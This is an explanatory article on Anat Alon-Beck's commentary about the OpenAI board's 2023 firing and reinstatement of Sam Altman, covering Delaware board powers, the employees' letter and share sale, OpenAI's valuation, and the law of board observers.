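# Anat Alon-Beck on the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

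## The firing, the board's legal powers and Alon-Beck's first comments

Anat Alon-Beck is a professor of law at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio. Since late 2023 she has commented on how the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back less than a week later. She studies corporate law, especially unicorns, the private startups worth a billion dollars or more whose shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange. Renee Jones of Boston College Law School brought that research to the attention of Congress when she testified on unicorns to the House Financial Services Committee, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Research by Law's Anat Alon-Beck cited to U.S. Congress* (2019). Alon-Beck has commented on OpenAI in press interviews, in a law review article on board observers written with Nizan Geslevich Packin,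 and in an opinion article on hybrid companies written with Seth Oranburg. In most unicorns the founders and their venture capital investors share control, but a charity controlled OpenAI in 2023, and much of the argument over the firing concerns that difference.

### 17 to 29 November 2023

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, told Altman on a video call that the board was dismissing him. The board announced the decision almost at once, writing that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in his leadership. Two months later, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the board had offered no other reason. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman,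 and he resigned from the company that evening.

Talks about Altman's return ran through the weekend and failed. Late on Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. The chronology in *OpenAI reinstalls Sam Altman as chief executive* (Hinks, 2023) lists him as the second of two interim chiefs. On Monday 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and Brockman jobs, and most of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them.

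On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced a deal to reinstate Altman under a new board. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) listed its members as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Only D'Angelo had sat on the old board. Altman got his job back but did not rejoin the board until March 2024. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 29 November. Murati returned to her former post, Brockman returned as president, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

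### A charity in control of a business

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, organized as a Delaware charity called OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit parent). Computing power soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the charity set up a subsidiary in which investors and employees could hold interests with capped returns (the capped-profit subsidiary). Returns above the cap were to go to the charity.

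Fortune (2023) reviewed a map of the corporate structure from late 2022 and reported that the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by OpenAI's employees and minority investors, among them Microsoft and several venture capital firms. The investors had a claim on profits but no influence over decisions. One of them told the magazine anonymously that investors had no advance notice of the firing. OpenAI had been open about this structure. Transform Finance's *What can the OpenAI saga teach us about AOEs?* quotes the company's own description, in which most directors were independent and held no stake, and "the Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors."

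Fan and Nguyen, in an article on the governance of AI startups, list the six people on the nonprofit's board on the day of the firing. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The independent directors were D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Those three and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, attribute the firing to the three independent directors. That is fair as a description of who drove it, but it leaves out Sutskever's vote, which was needed because three votes of six would have been a tie. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year and were not replaced, so four votes were enough for a majority.

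No one above the directors could overrule them or vote them out. Stockholders elect an ordinary company's board, and a holder of most of the votes can change it, but a charity has no stockholders, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity has its legal home, and California, where it operates, supervised it from outside. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, addressed to those two officials about OpenAI's later restructuring, calls them the company's "primary regulators". They can act against directors who betray a charity's purpose, but they have no say in who runs its day-to-day business.

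### Whether the board had the power to fire Altman

Delaware law puts directors in charge of a corporation's affairs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) includes among its lessons for boards of every kind that the board, not the chief executive, is legally responsible for the business. Under the state's corporation statute, a majority of the directors at a meeting with a quorum can act for the whole board unless the charter or bylaws require a larger vote, and the same default applies to corporations without stock. Four directors out of six could therefore remove a chief executive without first proving misconduct.

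Directors must use their powers consistently with their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and with loyalty to the organisation and its purpose. The leading Delaware authority on charities is *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 decision of the state's Supreme Court about a family foundation's dealings in shares. The court held that directors of a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. It also held that judges may not second-guess the facially valid decisions of a charity's directors any more than those of business directors, which means that the business judgment rule applies to charities too. Under that rule, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the organisation. A challenger who cannot rebut the presumption loses as long as the decision was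 rational.

A recent ruling shows how much room this leaves for dismissing a chief executive. Arthur Demoulas had run Market Basket, a chain of ninety New England grocery stores, profitably for years but resisted oversight. Three independent directors, a majority of the five-member board, suspended and later fired him. In April 2026 Travis Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, upheld both decisions in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026). He accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and that the directors had not acted because of any problem with the business, but held that a board may also weigh how a chief executive treats it. Demoulas complained that the directors had relied on rumours of a planned staff walkout and should have investigated before suspending him. Laster answered that how much to find out before acting is a business judgment. Quoting an earlier case,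 he described the rule protecting such judgments as "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates."

The Market Basket case closely parallels OpenAI's on secrecy, the point that drew most criticism in 2023. The Market Basket directors formed a committee that excluded a colleague who they thought would pass information to Demoulas. ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required* explains that their rational, good-faith belief was enough, even if it later proved wrong. Toner gave much the same reason for not telling Altman and Brockman, saying in 2024 that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had learned of the plan. Laster also criticised *Koch v. Stearn*, a 1992 decision in which the court undid a chief executive's removal because the other directors had not shown him their draft resolutions. The Delaware Supreme Court later vacated that decision.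 The executive in *Koch* controlled most of the stockholder votes and, with warning, could have replaced a hostile director. Altman had no such votes, so even *Koch* would have helped him little.

Brockman posted on the night of the firing that every director except him was on the call with Altman. Delaware courts have held since 1915 that a special board meeting requires due notice to all the directors, and a court can set aside what a board does without it. Neither Altman nor Brockman sued, so no judge ruled on whether the four directors who removed Altman had given the notice that OpenAI's bylaws required. Defective notice would probably have delayed his removal by only a few days, because the same majority could have called a proper meeting and voted again.

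The Market Basket case is a limited guide because it is a trial court's ruling about a family company with stockholders, and it came more than two years after OpenAI's board acted. For a charity, the harder question is what loyalty requires when the mission and the business conflict, and OpenAI's directors faced that question within days. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview reported by Robison (2023), Toner said a company lawyer had pressed the directors to resign, arguing that they would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI collapsed. Toner regarded this as intimidation. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI," says Helen Toner*, she was responding to this pressure when she said the company's collapse could be "consistent with the mission".

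*Oberly* partly supports each side. The lawyer's argument was too broad, because the directors owed their loyalty to the charity's purpose and had no duty to maximise the value of employees' or investors' stakes. But the subsidiary was the charity's most valuable asset and its main means of pursuing that purpose, so directors who let it collapse would have needed an honest and informed belief that the mission was better off without it. Toner's stated aim was instead to make OpenAI stronger, and the business judgment rule protects that sort of belief.

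### Whether the board used that power well

The board had the authority to fire Altman, whether or not firing him was a good decision. The business judgment rule is designed to keep courts from deciding whether it was. The evidence on that question comes from the former directors, a law firm's review and sworn testimony.

The directors explained so little publicly that people guessed at their reasons. Fortune (2023) reported that over the first weekend the company told employees the firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with financial, business, safety or security practices, and attributed it to a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board. A popular theory at the time was that the directors feared Altman was selling AI products too fast. In December, Toner denied that AI safety was the reason and said the problem was a lack of trust.

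Toner gave details in a podcast interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the best known of them, that the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. Toner also said that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had tried to get her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three contested changes to GPT-4, and Toner later found that it had approved one.

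The directors' case rests on the pattern, since several of these, taken singly, look like lapses that a board might settle with a stern conversation. A part-time board with no staff of its own depends on its chief executive for nearly everything it knows, so it cannot supervise if it cannot believe what it is told. This matters more at OpenAI, where no stockholders are watching as well. Sutskever supported this account in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had relied heavily on material from Murati. He also testified that the process had been rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience.

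The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings on 8 March 2024. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not conducted a full inquiry, warned important stakeholders or let Altman answer their concerns.

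The review found that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, which means the directors had a choice, but it left open whether they chose badly. Altman's supporters overstated this finding when they took it as vindication. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, also had an interest in its outcome because they owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman. OpenAI did not release the full report. Toner and McCauley responded that deception and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable in a company building technology like OpenAI's. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reported that by May they had argued in the *Economist* that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance had shown the need for outside regulation.

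WilmerHale's criticism of the process is harder to answer, as the Market Basket case shows. Those directors gave Demoulas a written list of concerns in August 2024 and raised them with him again over the following months. In 2025 they suspended him while a law firm investigated, tried mediation, and only then fired him. They had hired public relations advisers and planned for a revolt, because they had seen one in 2014. An earlier board, which also had the legal power to fire Demoulas, had done so that year, partly for withholding information from it. Employees walked out, customers stayed away, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Demoulas and his sisters then bought out the other side of the family for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive.

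According to WilmerHale, OpenAI's directors did not expect their decision to destabilise the company. They had no prepared explanation for employees and no successor who would hold the post against Altman. Murati, whom they had chosen, signed the employees' letter. According to Hagey's reporting, the board also never convinced executives or staff that Altman had to go. The board had a sound reason for some of its secrecy before the vote, but it did not need to stay nearly silent afterwards, and doing so left Altman's side to supply the story. *Developments in the Law*, a survey of AI governance in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes the reversal to Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force", and suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted from its original commitments. Better preparation might not have overcome that pressure, but it would at least have given employees something to weigh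 against it.

*OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reported testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's suit that the directors had followed bad legal advice when they fired Altman. Outside experts quoted in the article thought poor governance was the likelier cause. Both explanations could be true, and neither weakens the board's claim that it had the power to fire him. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on advisers they have chosen with reasonable care, so bad advice would tend to excuse the four directors in court. It would be less of an excuse for how they managed the crisis, since legal advice that a board may act is little help in predicting whether the staff will stay.

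### The Yahoo Finance interview

Alon-Beck's first known comments on the affair date from these weeks, in an interview with Yahoo Finance headlined "Lessons from the corporate governance 'mess' at OpenAI". Her university, Case Western Reserve, posted a short notice of the interview on 8 December 2023, *Law's Anat Alon-Beck examines OpenAI drama* (2023). According to the notice, Alon-Beck, then an assistant professor, discussed the events that ended with the chief executive's return and an overhaul of the board. The notice does not quote her, and repeated searches have not found the text of the interview.

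The word "mess" in the headline therefore cannot safely be attributed to Alon-Beck. *Fortune* had already used it on 20 November to describe OpenAI's approach to governance when summarizing the views of experts it had consulted. There is also no record from 2023 of whether Alon-Beck thought the board had exceeded its authority or had used a lawful power badly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Anat Alon-Beck* lists her posts for a Columbia Law School site, and none is devoted to the firing. The closest, written with Packin in May 2024, concerns board observers.

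## The employees' letter, their shares and the company's valuation

Altman's strongest support after the firing came from OpenAI's own staff, many of whom also stood to gain financially from his return.

### The letter of 20 November 2023

On the Monday after the firing, employees sent the directors a letter, which InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes at length. They complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations despite many requests, and said the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company. They wanted every director to resign, new independent directors to take over, and Altman and Brockman to return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and follow the two men to Microsoft, though this wording didn't commit anyone to leaving.

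The employees' threat to leave was believable because they had jobs to go to at Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had announced before the stock market opened that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI group there. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, the signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees. Microsoft was also willing to have Altman return to OpenAI, provided the directors resigned and the company changed its governance.

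Late that morning in New York, Shontell (2023) reported in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed the letter. The South China Morning Post later gave the count as more than 700 of roughly 770, or about nine in ten. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The other three remaining directors still held their position, so his change of mind did not decide the matter. Shontell thought D'Angelo was the most likely to change sides next.

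### The share sale

Unlike employees of a listed company, who can sell their shares on any trading day, OpenAI's employees had to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale to chosen investors at a set price. One was nearly complete when the board fired Altman. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading it at a valuation of $86 billion, almost three times the $29 billion of early 2023. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the deal could close as early as December. The buyers had not yet wired the money. Thrive was still going ahead, but it assumed that Altman would return, and Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without him.

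Employees held units in OpenAI's capped-profit subsidiary, not ordinary shares. Returns on these units were capped, which Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, counts among the features that distinguish OpenAI from ordinary startups. The units' sale price still depended on what outside investors would pay.

Suppose an employee holds units that amount to 0.001% of the company and plans to sell half of them. The figures ignore tax, fees and the cap.

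| Outcome | Cash received | Paper value of the units kept |
|---|---|---|
| The sale closes at $86 billion | $430,000 | $430,000 |
| Investors halve the price, to $43 billion | $215,000 | $215,000 |
| The sale fails and the valuation falls back to $29 billion | $0 | $290,000 |
| The sale fails and the units become worthless | $0 | $0 |

The case in the last row was plausible, because some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero. The South China Morning Post reported, however, that the move seemed designed to put pressure on the board. A job at Microsoft would have replaced this employee's salary but not, by itself, the value of the units. Such an employee had good reason to want Altman back, even with no opinion of him as a manager.

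Money probably doesn't fully explain why nine in ten employees signed, since recent hires would have had little or nothing to sell. Loyalty was another motive. Before the letter came out, many employees posted the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Employees were also angry, and the signatories' complaint about missing evidence is believable, given how little the directors had explained to anyone. Signing also became less risky as more people signed, and once 500 colleagues had threatened to leave, anyone who held out risked being left at a company with few people in it.

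If Shontell's information was right, the staff had help from a venture capital firm in drafting the letter. Investors and employees both wanted to protect the share price. It is impossible to tell from the signatures whether employees acted out of loyalty, anger or self-interest, because all three were reasons to make the same demand that week.

### Alon-Beck on the valuation

Within days of Altman's return, the *Financial Times* asked Alon-Beck about the share sale, which was going ahead. A repost of the article, Today in the Markets' *Share sale set to test financial impact of OpenAI’s leadership turmoil*, includes her full comment. "It hurt their valuation — we all know that. It's just a mess," she said, adding that the valuation would not rise "without them now taking the proper measures". She therefore used the word "mess" about OpenAI herself, whether or not she wrote the Yahoo Finance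 headline. She also called it "not good" that D'Angelo had kept his seat when the other directors who fired Altman lost theirs.

The claim that the turmoil hurt the valuation is true for the short term. Before the firing, sellers were offering blocks of OpenAI's private shares at prices that valued the company above $100 billion, but that market disappeared on the Friday. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, told the *Financial Times* that the episode had "almost destroyed a lot of value". But he thought the company was as good as it had been a week earlier, or better, and other investors still expected the $29 billion valuation to treble.

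They were about right. The sale closed in early 2024, and press reports that February put OpenAI's valuation between $80 billion and $86 billion. This is decent evidence that the firing did no lasting damage, but not proof, because the buyers had settled on $86 billion beforehand and might have paid more in a quieter year.

After that the valuation rose to $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025. In August 2025 Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported plans for another staff sale at a valuation of $500 billion. The sale closed that October and totalled $6.6 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. A $122 billion funding round in March 2026 raised the valuation to $852 billion. In November 2026 Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25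 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the latest valuation at $1.25 trillion, more than fourteen times that of the 2023 tender. Within a week the amount raised at that valuation had reached $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The invented employee's unsold half would now be worth $6.25 million on paper, before allowing for new shares issued since.

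Whether this refutes Alon-Beck depends on what the "proper measures" were, and the article only implies one, replacing D'Angelo. He was still a director when the company sold shares at a $500 billion valuation, so if his departure was a condition, the prediction failed. On a looser reading, OpenAI did take measures when it brought in Taylor and Summers, commissioned the WilmerHale review, and in March 2024 added three more outside directors, a whistleblower hotline and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. Those steps may have reassured investors. But almost any company does something after a crisis, so on this reading almost any later rise in valuation would confirm the prediction.

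Changes to OpenAI's corporate structure are a more plausible explanation for the rise in its valuation than changes to its board. Two investors told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that Altman's return could lead to a simpler structure with a clearer focus on returns, and buyers in the October 2024 round reportedly secured a right to reclaim their money if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. But those buyers accepted a valuation of $157 billion while the charity was still in control. The growth of ChatGPT probably explains more of the rise than any governance reform. In April 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) reported doubts among backers, one of whom complained of a "deeply unfocused company" that was chasing business customers while it had a billion users of ChatGPT. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, answered that investors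 had wanted more of the March round than was on sale.

### Alon-Beck's earlier work on startup employees

For several years before OpenAI's crisis, Alon-Beck had been writing about employees who held shares they could not sell. None of the three articles described here concerns OpenAI, and she is not known to have applied them to the letter, so the connections to it are inferences from her work rather than positions she has taken.

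The first article is *Unicorn Stock Options* (Alon-Beck, 2019), published in the *Columbia Business Law Review*. Startups once went public or were sold about four years after their founding, but by the time of the article the average was eleven. That upset the usual bargain, in which employees accept lower salaries in exchange for options to buy shares at a fixed price. The options typically vest (become the employee's to use) over four years. Employees who stay have up to ten years to use them, but those who leave typically have ninety days. They must then give up the options or pay the purchase price, and often tax, for shares they may never be able to sell. Alon-Beck calls this rule "golden handcuffs" and argues that it keeps people from moving to younger firms where they might do more good.

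Alon-Beck considers tender offers as one remedy, and her main example is Uber's. In December 2017 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank bought shares from Uber's employees and early investors, some of whom had borrowed money to exercise their options. Participants needed at least 10,000 shares and enough wealth to count as accredited investors, and current employees could sell only half their stake. Alon-Beck asks what became of everyone who did not qualify. She argues more broadly that most employees are minority shareholders with little say in whether or when they can sell. She also wrote about this for a wider audience the same year in *When Unicorn Employees Revolt and Push for IPO*, an opinion article for Bloomberg Law.

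This fits OpenAI's staff in 2023 fairly well. They held units instead of options, so the ninety-day rule did not affect them, but they too depended on a sale that other people controlled. OpenAI's exit papers also threatened departing employees with the loss of vested units unless they promised not to criticise the company, *Vox* reported in May 2024. Staff who had talked of leaving for Microsoft may have been risking those units without knowing it. Altman apologised after the report, and OpenAI dropped the clause.

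The second article, *Times They Are A-Changin'* (Alon-Beck 2021, copyright 2020), discusses how much power such employees can have. It describes technology workers organising, striking and speaking out against their employers. Skilled people are scarce, so a company that loses its reputation among them struggles to grow. Alon-Beck argues that corporate law can protect directors who take employees' interests into account. Public companies that adopt such a policy, Alon-Beck argues, should write it into their charters and report on the results, as public benefit corporations do.

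The revolt at OpenAI supports the article's point about scarcity better than its point about purpose. The workers in the article wanted their employers to look beyond profit. OpenAI's directors already had a charitable purpose that came before profit, and the employees who overturned their decision had the company's investors on their side. The employees also appealed to the mission in their letter, so it would be unfair to call this a revolt against it. But the case shows that employees will not necessarily argue for the public interest when directors listen to them.

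The third, *Bargaining Inequality* (Alon-Beck, 2022), is about employees' access to company information. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets stockholders inspect a company's books for a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares. Alon-Beck found from companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission that unicorns were making employees waive this right, until the company's first public sale of stock, as a condition of receiving options. Delaware's courts had not yet decided whether such waivers were allowed, and she urged them and the legislature not to allow them.

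Her proposed remedy would have done little for OpenAI's staff. They held their units through limited liability companies, which section 220 does not cover. Delaware's separate statute for those companies expressly allows the founding agreement to restrict what members may see. In November 2023, staff had few ways to check whether $86 billion was a good price.

### A range of values, and shares sold without permission

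The 2022 article also gives a reason to distrust every valuation quoted above. Late investors in a private company often negotiate protections, such as a right to get their money back before anyone else is paid. If someone pays $10 for a protected share and the company multiplies that price by all its shares, it values the employees' unprotected ones at $10 too, although they are worth less. Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses OpenAI and transparency* (2024) reports that Alon-Beck told Yahoo Finance that OpenAI's limited transparency and unusual structure made the standard methods less reliable, and that people should treat its valuation as a range. Later figures support this advice. In September 2026, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported that investors had offered $1.2 trillion while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion,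 a gap of $300 billion, which was the company's entire valuation in March 2025.

Alon-Beck wrote about OpenAI's shares again in May 2026, in *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A special purpose vehicle is a shell company set up for one transaction, in this case to hold a stake in a private company for many investors. On 11 May, OpenAI had announced that transfers of its equity through such vehicles might be invalid if made without its permission. Its rival Anthropic went further, saying that transfers were void if its board had not approved them.

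Alon-Beck argues that the companies had benefited from these arrangements for years. Federal law requires a private company to publish regular financial reports once it has too many shareholders of record, but a vehicle with a thousand investors can count as a single shareholder. Her earlier articles describe a similar gap for employees, whom Congress removed from the count in 2012. She says the companies objected to the arrangements only when they began preparing to go public and wanted to know who owned their shares. Their objections left outside investors unsure whether they owned anything.

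The timing is slightly less convenient than that suggests, because OpenAI had urged investors to be careful of such offers the previous August, as Ha (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns against SPVs and other ‘unauthorized’ investments*. The main charge still holds, because the warning came after years of growth in the market.

Transfer restrictions also leave employees dependent on company-approved sales. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at the $852 billion valuation, this time without outside buyers. Three months later, investors were paying a price almost 50% higher.

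## Microsoft's board observer and influence without a vote

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but like OpenAI's employees, it had no formal say in Altman's firing. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, reports that Microsoft had invested $13 billion under agreements made between 2019 and early 2023 but had no right to appoint a director, and that the board dismissed Altman without telling Microsoft first. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed Microsoft to put a director on the charity's board, but it never used that right, and the 2023 agreement left it out. One Microsoft director, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023.

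OpenAI announced Microsoft's observer seat on 29 November, eight days after the deal to bring Altman back, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. Microsoft sent Deannah Templeton, a vice president who worked on partnerships in its technology and research division. Packin and Alon-Beck blur this sequence in the abstract of *Board Observers*, writing that Microsoft became an observer "during OpenAI's internal discord and CEO removal". No observer watched the firing or had a chance to influence it, so the seat is better evidence of what an investor asks for after a board surprises it than of how observers influence a board.

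### The argument of "Board Observers"

The article appeared in the *Illinois Law Review* in 2025 and is Alon-Beck's fullest scholarly work to touch on the crisis. It covers venture capital in general, with OpenAI as the best-known example, and presents both authors' views.

Delaware law entitles a director to see the corporation's information. In *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post based on their article, Packin and Alon-Beck explain that an observer has only the rights that the investor and the company agree in a contract. *The Board Observer* (Gasaway and Winter, 2025) describes the usual terms. The observer may attend all board and committee meetings and receive the directors' papers, but has to leave when the board takes legal advice, because sharing that advice with an outsider would usually destroy the privilege that keeps it confidential. Companies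 often also hold back trade secrets, especially from an investor that might compete with them.

Board observers do not normally owe fiduciary duties. Zeberkiewicz (2014) argues in *Considerations in Drafting Board Observer Arrangements* that they should not, because they have no control over a corporation's assets or business. Directors must keep board discussions confidential as part of their duty of loyalty, but observers must do so only if their contract requires it. The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's American trade body, used to include in its model contract a promise that observers would treat information in a "fiduciary manner", but it removed those words in 2020.

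A board observer does not owe a director's duties but also lacks a director's protections. Gasaway and Winter point out that courts would not apply the business judgment rule to an observer's conduct, and that the company does not automatically pay the legal costs of an observer who is sued.

Packin and Alon-Beck attribute much of the observer role's appeal to regulation. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, and courts have also applied it to different people who represent the same company. An investor that competes with a startup may therefore ask for an observer instead of a director. Foreign investors had a similar reason to prefer observers, because the government committee that reviews foreign deals for security risks (CFIUS) once examined only deals that could give a foreigner control.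 That reason has weakened because the committee can now review smaller investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data if they come with an observer seat. Packin and Alon-Beck acknowledge that the committee has been trying to close the loophole.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) imposes strict duties on people who manage pension money. Packin and Alon-Beck say observers let venture funds watch their investments without the exposure that comes with a board seat. A fund with a large share of pension money can avoid ERISA's duties if it holds contractual rights to influence how its companies are managed, and funds often list an observer seat among those rights. A fund may therefore have to show pension regulators that an observer seat gives it influence, while showing antitrust regulators that the same seat does not harm competition.

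Only the antitrust reason applied to Microsoft, an American company investing its own money.

Packin and Alon-Beck argue more broadly that observers give investors "control without formal control". They also raise startup boards' habit of deciding by consensus, which helps explain how that could be true. If directors seldom hold a contested vote, an observer who can speak but not vote gives up little. This explanation fits OpenAI poorly in November 2023 because its board was divided.

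### What the courts have said about observers

In both posts, Packin and Alon-Beck discuss the Third Circuit's decision in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019). Tibet Pharmaceuticals was a holding company that controlled a Chinese maker of traditional medicines. It sold three million shares to the public at $5.50 each without disclosing that the manufacturer had defaulted on a government loan and faced a court judgment for repayment. A state-owned bank later auctioned the manufacturer's assets, and the share price collapsed.

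Investors sued several people, including Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs. The company's registration statement, the disclosure document for the share sale, listed both men as non-voting observers chosen by the investment bank that had arranged the sale. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes directors, and anyone named in the statement as "performing similar functions", liable for errors in it almost regardless of fault. The company also warned in the statement that the observers might "significantly influence" the board's decisions, and the trial judge thought a jury should decide whether this made them similar enough to directors for Section 11 to apply.

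The appeals court disagreed by two votes to one. The majority noted that the men could not vote, were aligned with the investment bank instead of the company, and could not be removed by shareholders. Judge Thomas Hardiman compared them to a respected investment analyst, who may sway a board without resembling a member of it. Judge Robert Cowen dissented, arguing that Congress had required only "similar" functions.

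In *The Board Whisperers*, a May 2024 post for Oxford's law faculty, Packin and Alon-Beck take the case to mean that observers do not carry the same liabilities as directors, "at least under securities laws". That reading is too broad, because the court was interpreting one phrase in one section and looked only at how the registration statement described the two men. The court listed other securities laws that investors could still use, including the main anti-fraud rule. Under that rule, an observer who trades on what directors say in private can be liable for insider trading. The case also has no direct bearing on antitrust, the area of law that mattered to Microsoft.

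English law treats someone as a shadow director, whatever the paperwork says, if the official directors are accustomed to following that person's instructions. A shadow director takes on many of a director's duties. Packin and Alon-Beck suggest that an observer with extremely pervasive influence could fall into this category in Britain, whereas American courts might defer to the contract. Microsoft would probably not have met the English test at OpenAI in 2023. The directors fired Altman without consulting it, and their one reversal, made under pressure from several sides, does not show that they were accustomed to following Microsoft's instructions.

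### How common observers are

Packin and Alon-Beck argue that board observers are important, citing a National Venture Capital Association survey of finance chiefs at venture capital firms from the last quarter of 2023. In that survey, 82% of the firms used board observers. Gasaway and Winter add that 21% planned to appoint more. Neither their memorandum nor Packin and Alon-Beck's summaries give the number of firms that answered, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to the industry. The survey also counts firms rather than the companies they invest in, so a firm with one observer among fifty investments counts the same as a firm with fifty observers.

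According to the article's abstract, every surveyed firm managing more than $500 million used observers. *The Board Whisperers* adds that this was the survey's lowest size bracket. That cannot be right as written, because every firm surveyed would then have used observers, and 18% did not. The lowest bracket probably covered firms managing less than $500 million, and would then include all of that 18%. The abstract's version is consistent with this and is safer to quote.

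In the same post, Packin and Alon-Beck write that such widespread adoption highlights observers' role in improving transparency and reducing the risk of litigation, but the survey shows only that investors use them. Gasaway and Winter suggest that investors use them because founders have become reluctant to give up board seats, and the lead investor in a funding round may be the only one to get one. On that account, an observer seat is often what an investor accepts when it can't get a board seat. Observer seats are rare at listed companies, which have to publish regular reports, though *Are Boardroom Observers White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (Lee and Muthyala, 2026) discusses activist investors who have taken them there.

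### What an observer could have done on 17 November

The table compares what a director, an observer and an investor with neither role could have known and done on the day of the firing. It assumes that the observer had the usual contract.

| Position | Before the vote | During the meeting | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Entitled to notice and to the board's information | Could argue and vote | Could ask a court to set aside a meeting held without proper notice |
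| Observer | Entitled to the notice and papers promised in the contract, except legal advice | Could argue if admitted, but not vote | Could claim breach of contract |
| Investor with neither role | Entitled to nothing | Absent | Could use its money and commercial ties |

A director had much stronger rights than an observer, but those rights might have made little difference when the board removed Altman. Altman and Brockman were both directors, and the other four directors still kept the plan from them. The four would have had just as much reason to hide it from someone who reported to Microsoft. They could have talked privately before any formal meeting, and an observer's contract would normally have let them exclude the observer while they discussed their lawyers' advice.

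A director appointed by Microsoft could not have saved Altman with a vote, because a seventh director on his side would have made the count four to three against him. A Microsoft appointee who discovered the plan would have owed loyalty to the charity and could not simply have told Microsoft. An observer might have been freer to do so, depending on the contract.

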